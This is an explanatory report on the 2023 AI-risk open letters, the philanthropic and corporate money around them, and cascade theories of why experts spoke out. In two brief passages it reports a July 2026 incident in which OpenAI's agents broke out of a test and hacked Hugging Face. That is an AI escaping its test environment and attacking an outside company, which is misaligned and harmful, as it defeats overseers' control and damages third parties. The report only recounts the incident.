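# Philanthropic funding and organized advocacy behind the 2023 statements on AI risk

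## The 2023 statements, the groups behind them and three explanations

During 2023, thousands of people, including leading computer scientists, heads of AI companies and politicians, signed warnings that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Many of them had never said so in public. The idea was old, but until then it had been held mostly by a small circle of researchers and writers. People still disagree about what caused this surge in statements. Two nonprofits funded by private donations, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), wrote and circulated the two best-known texts. Some critics conclude that rich donors' money produced the alarm. Others think that people spoke up because their colleagues had, or that experts changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, the chatbot and the language model that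 OpenAI had released in November 2022 and March 2023.

### The two texts and their signers

The first statement was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March and usually called the pause letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 had been released eight days earlier. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree on one quickly. Its other proposals include outside audits, new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm. Most readers remember its series of rhetorical questions, which starts with propaganda and lost jobs and ends with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

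CAIS published the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told the New York Times that he wanted it short because a list of thirty remedies would have diluted the message, and people who disagreed about the exact danger or the cure could still sign a single sentence (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

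The main events of the year ran as follows.

- 22 March: FLI publishes the pause letter. A copy leaks onto social media before the planned date, and false names get onto the list.
- 29 March: Fortune (2023) counts more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI.
- 31 March: the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) gives a tally of over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors.
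- May: Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, quits Google so that he can talk more freely about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic meet President Biden. On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI asks a Senate subcommittee for regulation.
- 30 May: CAIS publishes the extinction statement with more than 350 signatures, and newspapers around the world carry it the same day.
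- October: Politico reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, is paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, puts their number at more than a dozen.
- November: the British government hosts the first global AI Safety Summit.

The letter and the statement share some signatories, including Mostaque, Yoshua Bengio (who shared Hinton's Turing Award) and Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard textbook on AI). Bengio and Russell had also advised FLI on drafting its letter, so the two texts are hardly independent evidence of what the field thought. The big difference is in the company chiefs. Few people at the leading labs signed the pause letter, whereas Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement.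 This is understandable, since the statement, unlike the letter, did not call on them to stop work or do anything else. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award and then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign the statement, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) neither did any of Meta's leaders.

Neither text contains a probability. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that CAIS had also left out what the risks were, how severe they were and who should deal with them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sign the CAIS statement as sincerely as someone who puts it at one in two, because even a one in a hundred chance of everyone dying is alarming. The pause letter leaves room for even more views, since it also includes the concerns of people who worry only about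 jobs or propaganda.

In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. A large majority of those who replied did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Only 37 of the 143 people they emailed replied, and the paper was not peer-reviewed, so the proportions should not carry much weight. The answers still show that a signature is not an estimate of the danger. An expert could also have raised his estimate that spring without signing anything, so explaining why people signed is a separate task from explaining why experts came to think the danger greater, if they did.

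### The donors and the nonprofits

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them give to global health or animal welfare. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing human extinction, because its members believe extinction would prevent all future lives as well as end the present ones. This part took up the risk from AI long before most governments did.

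Open Philanthropy was the largest donor. It is a grantmaker with ties to EA, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) dated the start of its AI safety funding to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It chooses causes by considering how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money others give to it, and how much additional money could achieve. Few other donors were funding work on extinction risk from AI, which helps to explain why a funder of malaria vaccines and housing reform was also paying for AI safety research.

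FLI began in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its stated aim is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that says it works to reduce society-wide risks from AI through research, advocacy and building up the field.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects applications, a changing group of assessors recommends grants, and outside donors pay them. The main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The fund's listed grants include ones to FLI in 2019 and 2020 and to CAIS from 2023. Later in 2023, FLI is also listed as a donor, funding other groups alongside Tallinn.

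These donors, the groups they support and the people on those groups' payrolls make up the network whose influence is in dispute. It is hard to say who belongs to it, and the answer can depend on the date. The fund's list includes a large 2024 grant from Tallinn to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio then directed. That grant may put Bengio in the network by 2024, but it cannot have caused him to sign both texts in 2023.

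### Three explanations

The campaign explanation is that funded groups produced the surge through planned outreach and by placing people near decision-makers. It still has supporters. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, claimed Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global public relations campaign. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. This large gap is weak evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to American philanthropy. An opinion piece in the online magazine spiked (2023) had similarly charged that money from Moskovitz and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, had "bought respectability" for what its author regarded as fringe beliefs.

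Another explanation is that the AI companies had the motive. On the day CAIS published its sentence, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz remarked that the group's funding was opaque and speculated about a link to the AI executives who were asking for regulation. The Los Angeles Times reported his remark in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) and recalled that Facebook and other social media firms had once asked for rules and were then given a say when lawmakers wrote them. The feared result is usually called regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its donors. The philanthropic and corporate explanations should be kept separate, since a philanthropist who fears extinction and a company that wants a friendly regulator may pay for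 the same message for opposite reasons.

The cascade explanation is that people spoke out because others had, without central direction. A researcher who has worried for years may have kept quiet for fear of sounding foolish. Once Hinton has spoken, that fear shrinks, the researcher speaks, and the next person finds it easier still. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* fits this explanation closely, since it gives the statement's purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the severe risks seriously. In the technical sense, common knowledge means that everybody knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

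Independent updating is the view that each expert revised their opinion in response to evidence, chiefly the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pause letter's footnotes fit this view fairly well, because the case for danger had been in print for years while the evidence about abilities was new. FLI cited twelve works for the claim that such systems pose profound risks, and eleven of them dated from before 2023 (Tegmark and Hendrycks each wrote or co-wrote one). For the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, it cited two works, both about GPT-4 and both from March 2023, the month of the letter.

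All three explanations could be true at once. GPT-4 may have changed a professor's mind, Hinton's resignation may have made it respectable to say so, and an email from a nonprofit may have provided the occasion. The Australian broadcaster ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that CAIS published its statement after "convincing major industry players to come out publicly" with their concerns. That describes a campaign, though the concerns apparently already existed. CAIS may even have set out to start a cascade, in which case the campaign and cascade explanations describe the same event. To weigh the explanations, we would need to know whether the professors would have spoken anyway, later or in smaller numbers, without the donors and their grantees, and whether the same emails sent in 2021 would have produced a similar list of names.

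History does not run that experiment, but the explanations do lead one to expect different things on points that can be checked.

| | Campaign | Cascade | Independent updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did money come before the statements? | Yes, and it went to the groups that organized them | Makes little difference | Makes little difference; donors may react to the same evidence as experts |
| Did people with no tie to the network speak out? | Few, and mostly when asked | Many, after well-known people had gone first | Many, soon after the new models appeared and in no particular order |
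| Did private beliefs move along with public ones? | Public statements moved further than private beliefs | Public statements moved further, because much of the worry was already there | Yes, and private beliefs moved first |
| Did organizers approach signatories before publication? | Yes, widely and by plan | Perhaps the first few; later signers came unasked | No need for it; people spoke on their own initiative |
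| Did governments change course where the network was strong? | Yes, and much less elsewhere | They followed the headlines and one another | They moved wherever officials took the new systems seriously |

Funding came before the statements, by years on Open Philanthropy's own account, but this is only weak support for the campaign explanation. A funder that had been at work since 2015 cannot by itself explain why the surge came in 2023 and not in 2019, unless its spending or methods changed shortly before. The row on approaches to signatories is also weak evidence, because almost every open letter starts with private requests to prominent people, including letters that nobody would call a campaign. It matters more how many people the organizers asked, and how many would have said the same thing without being asked.

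The row on governments is also hard to interpret, because donors would naturally put fellows and advisers in capitals that were already likely to act. If a government changed course where the network was strong, the network may have influenced it, or its openness to change may have attracted the funding.

The row on private beliefs would be the most informative, but it is the hardest to fill in. Hendrycks's remark about privately held worries, if it is right, counts against independent updating for the people he had in mind, since they were already worried before GPT-4. But he is not a neutral source. A record of what the same experts thought before 2023, made when they had no audience to please, would help check his claim.

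## The case that an organized campaign produced the statements

People who hold the campaign explanation usually argue that a few rich donors, most of them close to effective altruism, funded a set of nonprofits over several years. In this account, the nonprofits wrote the warnings, chose when to release them and recruited the famous signers. Those signers then made a view that many people had dismissed as science fiction respectable enough for ministers and senators to repeat. The explanation doesn't require that anyone bribed professors or changed their minds. Plenty of experts have vague worries but never write an open letter, so it may have been enough to pay somebody to draft a statement, send the emails and call the newspapers.

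Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the tech industry, has supplied much of the detail about the donors. She has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI, and she traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her estimate that these donors have put more than $1 billion into "existential risk" from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no grassroots. Her estimate includes money for research on the risk and efforts to reduce it, so it is much larger than any publicity budget.

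Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". The map includes university labs and blogs as well as advocacy groups, and they share a vocabulary but not necessarily a plan. This is a good reply to the view that hundreds of groups were following orders, but a weaker one to the claim about 2023, which needs only two groups, FLI and CAIS. Nobody disputes that they wrote the two texts and published the names.

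It is hard to know whether the signatories would have come forward without effective altruism, but some of the movement's admirers agree with its critics that it made the difference. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the geneticist Nadav Brandes, whom the agency met at an effective altruism conference in New York, credits the movement's "pioneers" and thinks nobody would take AI risk very seriously today without them. Like the critics, he was guessing at what would have happened without the movement, but he had no wish to discredit it, so the claim can't be dismissed as an attempt to smear it.

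### Believers and businesses

The argument has a sincere version and a commercial version, and critics often shift from one to the other. In the sincere version, donors and organizers believed that AI might kill everyone and funded the cause. In the commercial version, the alarm served the AI companies. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, alleged "astroturf" in December 2023, meaning a paid campaign passed off as popular feeling. Others had already asked in May whether the warnings were a marketing ploy. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that says its product could end civilization is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

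The statements could have had both sincere backers and companies that stood to gain from them. Economists call such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers," after the supporters of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws out of conviction, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold more whiskey when the bars were shut. The bootleggers did not have to pay the Baptists or even meet them. So Moskovitz and Hendrycks could have been sincere even if a company stood to gain, and their sincerity would not clear the company of acting in its own interest.

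AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, makes a version of the case that doesn't depend on a coordinated plot. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of long-term risk attracts money and powerful supporters because it suits the industry. They say companies lose nothing by having worried about superintelligence if it never comes or stays under control, and if it escapes control, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by paying for safety research and avoid answering for the harm it does now. They also object that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless line of future generations makes the risk outweigh any present injustice.

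The objection to the arithmetic is strong against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily or even decisively in what we do now. It is weaker against the extinction statement, which people can sign without considering future generations, because 1% of the eight billion people alive now is 80 million. The claim that such warnings never threaten a business also fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter. A six-month halt to training would have hurt the leading labs a great deal, but it would have helped companies that were behind. Musk, who signed the letter, was setting up his own AI company that spring.

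In a related charge from the American left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. That may explain why billionaires like the movement, but not why Hinton, who was leaving Google at the time, would sign a statement about extinction.

### What scholars have made of it

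Organizers in the AI safety movement have a friendlier term for much of this activity, field-building, which means drawing people to a subject and giving them careers, problems and places to publish. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. The paper describes four mechanisms that developed and spread the three ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

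All four work slowly, unlike a press campaign. If they mattered in 2023, it was because the field had by then produced people who could draft a letter and a literature for it to cite. This is probably the most defensible form of the campaign explanation. Its weakness is that Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community and not parallel ones. Foundations also pay for fellowships and prizes in public health and climate research, and without a comparison we cannot say whether AI safety was built more deliberately than those fields. Nor did field-building create the reputations of Hinton and Bengio, which they had earned long before it began.

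Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, to older ideas. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why so many companies want to build AGI. They argue that the motive is a set of values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, combined with the promise of a technological utopia. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies, beginning with transhumanism and ending with effective altruism and longtermism. If they are right, the people who build AGI and the people who fear it have drawn on the same ideas, which would explain, without a conspiracy, why the same donors funded both AI labs and groups that warn about them. But these ideologies are decades old, so they cannot explain why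 the statements came in 2023, and a belief with disreputable origins can still be true.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, two years after Politico's reports, David Sacks called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and added Weiss-Blatt's map to his polling argument. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum share this view, and that the organization supports nonpartisan work on the risks. The spokesperson disputed the motive but not the sums. Adelstein thought the sums were irrelevant, since a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people agree that it is serious. He also said that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If so, the funding had done little to persuade the public to worry about extinction.

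The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made the most ambitious attempt to add up the money in *The $43 Billion Machine*, released in late April 2026, but the totals are not very reliable. The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, describes a small network of effective altruist donors and people around Anthropic, with CAIS and FLI among its "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors".

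- **$37.8 billion "publicly committed".** This is an estimate of what a promise might one day be worth. The same figure stands in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which shows the working. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If each holds about 1.8% of the company, and it goes public at a value of $380 billion, each pledge comes to roughly $5.4 billion, and seven of them make $37.8 billion. The founders pledged it to charity at large, and none of it can have paid for anything in 2023.
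- **$5.9 billion already spent.** About two-thirds of this seems to be the $3.9 billion that Buzzetti attributes to Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, including malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. In his press release, Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, nevertheless describes the whole sum as support for Democrats and left-wing causes.
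- **$611 million in political gifts, 99.8% of it to Democrats.** In the summary, Buzzetti applies this percentage to the whole donor network, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Reed Hastings of Netflix. In the press release he applies the same 99.8% to Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The two groups are unlikely to match to the decimal, so at least one of the statements is probably a slip.

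Buzzetti has a point about some of the grants, since Open Philanthropy did fund causes on the left. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* found $11.75 million for a single criminal justice group, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, between 2016 and 2018. A spokesperson told the network that such grants ended in 2021. These grants are not evidence about AI either way. The total may even undercount philanthropy, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* credits Coefficient Giving alone with $7 billion.

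*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, notes that Buzzetti's own group, the Bull Moose Project, shares an address and financial links with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. These links do not make the sums wrong, just as Transformer's sum is not wrong merely because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Readers can check the arithmetic in both cases.

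By September 2026 the charge was close to official policy. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. A Trump political adviser then wrote a memo, which circulated in the White House, claiming that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Dario Amodei helped build the movement. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, quote his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying that she does not identify with the label, and he has also denied being a member. Histories of the movement usually start with two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and their 2009 pledge to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities.

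The administration's attacks did not calm the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and judges that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. Someone who believes in the Doomer Industrial Complex could take the poll as proof of its power, but the result may also reflect an incident in July that donors did not arrange, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

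Writers have made the same charge about newer letters. On 28 July 2026, some 1,300 employees of American AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to slow automated AI development. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, then published a long investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Its evidence is largely the ties of two nonprofits that helped with the letter. Leaders of one had worked at organizations linked to effective altruism, made certain political donations or kept an account on the movement's web forum, and the other had taken money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI. Almost everyone in a field this small has such ties, including people who disagree bitterly, so looking for them would turn up a network whether or not anybody had planned anything. The article also names Tallinn as the current head of FLI,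 when the head is Tegmark.

### The donors' stakes in AI companies

The commercial version of this case requires people who stood to gain, and on paper Moskovitz was one. In 2017 he and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and has since joined Anthropic.

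Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI, according to Forbes India. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said that any large return would go back into philanthropy and that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The shares were worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025.

The perception persisted, and in September 2026 Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, accused Moskovitz of using Anthropic equity to support METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and to pay for alarming journalism that raised the equity's value. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim but included replies. Moskovitz said that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, added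 that the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

These answers apply less well to May 2023, when CAIS published its sentence. The couple did not move the shares until 2025, so Moskovitz still had an ordinary investor's interest in Anthropic at the time. Even a nonprofit vehicle does not remove every interest, because the causes he supports will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. In 2026 the technology news site TNW made this point about the whole field, arguing that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations.

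The dates, though, count against these stakes as an explanation of the 2023 statements. Tuna and Moskovitz gave FLI $1 million a decade ago, two years before the OpenAI grant and about six before the Anthropic investment, so they were worried before they had anything in the companies to protect. The known payments also don't fit a corporate campaign, because they went from the philanthropists to the labs. A reader could still suspect that the investment affected which remedies Moskovitz and his grantees preferred, which is more reasonable than suspecting that it made him pretend to be afraid.

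### Would licensing have helped the leaders?

People had licensing in mind as the remedy. In his Senate testimony, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, and many people interpreted the two acts together. Neither the statement nor the pause letter contains a proposal for licensing.

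The case that licensing favors incumbents rests on fixed costs. If a license costs $5 million a year in tests, paperwork and lawyers, a company that spends $1 billion on training a model will hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank will have to close or sell itself. The large company will also have the staff to help the regulator write the tests. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download may be unable to comply, because they cannot control what happens to a model after its release.

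Supporters reply that the effect depends on the threshold. A rule that covers only the most expensive models would not affect start-ups, which already can't afford to train them. They add that an agency able to withdraw licenses could also shut down an incumbent, so a company seeking protection would take a risk by asking for one. Critics can answer that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a threshold that covers three companies today may cover three hundred in a few years unless it is regularly updated.

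Both sides have a point, and the word "license" cannot settle the argument. If the companies had spread the alarm to get regulation, they should later have spent money on getting it.

### What the companies did later

In August 2025, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network built around super PACs, which are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network started with more than $100 million and promised to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the others.

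Two accounts of the launch, Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, come from interested parties, but a CNBC report that Pixel Envy quotes lists nearly the same backers. Transformer also reports that Andreessen Horowitz had been behind the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and that OpenAI was hiring lobbyists in California to resist new rules.

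Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Its sister group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Pixel Envy quotes Taylor Lorenz of Wired, who found marketing agencies offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presents China's technological rise as a threat. These deals are a fair example of astroturfing, and Andreessen's firm is one of the main donors to the network behind them.

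This counts heavily against the commercial version for Andreessen Horowitz, and fairly heavily for OpenAI. The president of a company that had frightened the public to obtain regulation would be unlikely to finance the other side. The theory could still be right, because Brockman's funding may not reflect Altman's views, and OpenAI may have wanted rules in 2023 and changed its mind when a friendlier administration arrived. A single light national standard that overrides stricter state laws could also suit a large company very well. Altman's position has since changed again, and Curi and Caputo list him among the executives who called in September 2026 for slower development.

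In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, and that worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. He thinks companies would not discourage such talk if the fear were their marketing. This argument is persuasive about 2026 but less so about May 2023, when the chief executives themselves signed, because a company might well want its chief executive to talk about a danger and its engineers to keep quiet.

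Anthropic is the harder case because it has funded the side that wants regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First, a group that set out to raise at least $50 million and back candidates of both parties through two super PACs. The Public First and Leading the Future networks spent on opposite sides of the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores was running on tech regulation. Shortly before the vote, Molly White reported in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that a committee in the Leading the Future network had spent $6.3 million against him and one in the Public First network had spent about $3.5 million for him.

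White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, sees the contest as one between competitors, each trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Sacks has likewise accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture". The spending is consistent with their view, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic's founders believing the statement Dario Amodei signed in 2023. A better test would be whether Anthropic spends money to help pass a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

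## The case that people spoke out because others had

The donors and their motives matter less if most people spoke out because others had. A professor who saw Hinton's name on a warning may have decided that the danger must be real, since Hinton ought to know. Or the professor may have believed it for years and felt safe saying so only after seeing his name. The surge of warnings would have spread a belief in the first case and revealed an existing one in the second. Economists and sociologists have built models of both, and the models differ on how much evidence a long list of signatures provides.

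### Copying a belief

In an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how quickly this can happen. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint and sees all the earlier choices, but not the hints behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the person flips a coin.

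Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time. The first person follows his hint. The second person follows hers if it agrees with his choice, and flips a coin if it doesn't. There are four possible pairs of hints.

| First hint | Second hint | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 49% | A correct cascade |
| Right | Wrong | 21% | Half the time a correct cascade, half the time none |
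| Wrong | Right | 21% | Half the time a wrong cascade, half the time none |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% | A wrong cascade |

After two people, the chance of a correct cascade is 59.5%, the chance of a wrong one is 19.5%, and the chance of none is 21%. If both made the same choice, a third person whose own hint points the other way should still go along with them, because they have about a 57% chance of being right. The fourth person knows that the third would have gone along whatever his hint, so she learns nothing from his choice and reasons as he did, as does everyone after her. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that ten people choose without a cascade starting is about 4 in 10,000.

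In the long run about one cascade in four is wrong, so a queue of a thousand people is right about 75% of the time, hardly better than one person with a hint. If only eleven of them voted in secret, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. The queue does worse because everyone after the first few people adds their name but no new information.

This would weaken the case for counting the 350 signatures under the extinction statement as 350 expert judgments. In the model, if the best-informed person also decides first, and the others know how well informed he is, they all follow him. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to bring about a social change should concentrate on persuading early community leaders. CAIS listed Hinton and Bengio first, and other researchers would probably have been at least as willing to follow them as anyone else.

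But the model fits AI researchers rather badly, because it assumes that people see one another's choices and not the reasons for them. Researchers read each other's papers, and in the spring of 2023 they could try GPT-4 for themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone also sees the earlier hints. In that version, a long enough run of contrary hints overturns a mistake. They also note that a well-informed person who comes late can break a cascade, because that person has more reason to trust their own hint. LeCun had as good a claim to be well informed as Hinton, yet his refusal to sign did not stop the surge. This suggests that many signers relied on more than who else had signed.

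The model is much more plausible for signers from other fields. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Altman, but also the climate writer Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Congressman Ted Lieu. Tribe could reasonably defer to computer scientists on a technical question. His signature shows that he trusted them, and it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

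Information cascades are also fragile. The whole queue depends on what a few early people knew, so a single public hint, even one slightly weaker than each person's private hint, can make the next person use their own judgment again, however many have already joined. If the 2023 signers had only copied a belief, modest evidence against it should have made many of them drop it. This is hard to test because some of the most prominent new evidence, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, has supported the belief.

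### Waiting for company

People may also join in because it is safer to act in a larger group, without learning anything from one another. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

His example is a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. The two of them bring in the next, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window but nobody follows, so an almost identical crowd produces one rioter instead of a hundred.

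Let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, F(r) will have joined by the next step, and the process stops where F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, it stops after one person has acted, because nobody else has a threshold of one person or fewer.

Granovetter warns that we can't infer what individuals want from what the crowd does. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. For the same reason, the relative quiet of 2022 and the surge a year later do not show that few experts were worried about AI at first or that many more became worried. GPT-4's release might have slightly lowered experts' thresholds for speaking out, or one eminent person might have spoken out and met the threshold of others who were waiting.

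If people spoke out because others had, that would explain the timing of the surge, which the donations do not. But nobody measured how many others AI researchers in 2022 needed to see speak out before they would do so themselves. Without that measurement, the same explanation would fit a surge in 2019 or no surge at all.

The model also implies that the size of the grants is a poor guide to their effect, which is awkward for both sides of the argument about money. If one person's absence can stop a riot, persuading that person may achieve more than persuading the next fifty. A nonprofit with a small budget could therefore have caused a large surge, and one with a large budget could have achieved nothing.

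### Hiding a view

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who keep quiet about what they already think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asks why revolutions surprise almost everyone and look inevitable afterwards. He assumes that people choosing a public position consider the approval or punishment it will bring, which depends on how many others take the same position. They also consider the discomfort of misrepresenting their views, which grows with the distance between what they say and what they think. Kuran calls this misrepresentation preference falsification. While the opposition looks weak, people who detest a government support it in public, so the government looks secure. If the opposition then appears to grow even slightly, some of these people can decide to oppose the government openly, and their example leads others to do the same.

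Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who promised in public that the monarchy was about to fall, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* gives a similar account of the collapse of communism in eastern Europe in 1989, in which people hid their antipathy and so misled everyone, including themselves. He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that such upheavals would be easy to foresee if people had their preferences written on their foreheads.

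A researcher who feared extinction from AI in 2021 faced a much milder version of this choice, since she did not risk arrest. CAIS described something similar when it published the extinction statement, saying that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle. If CAIS was right about its signatories, they already held the belief and had not adopted it from one another.

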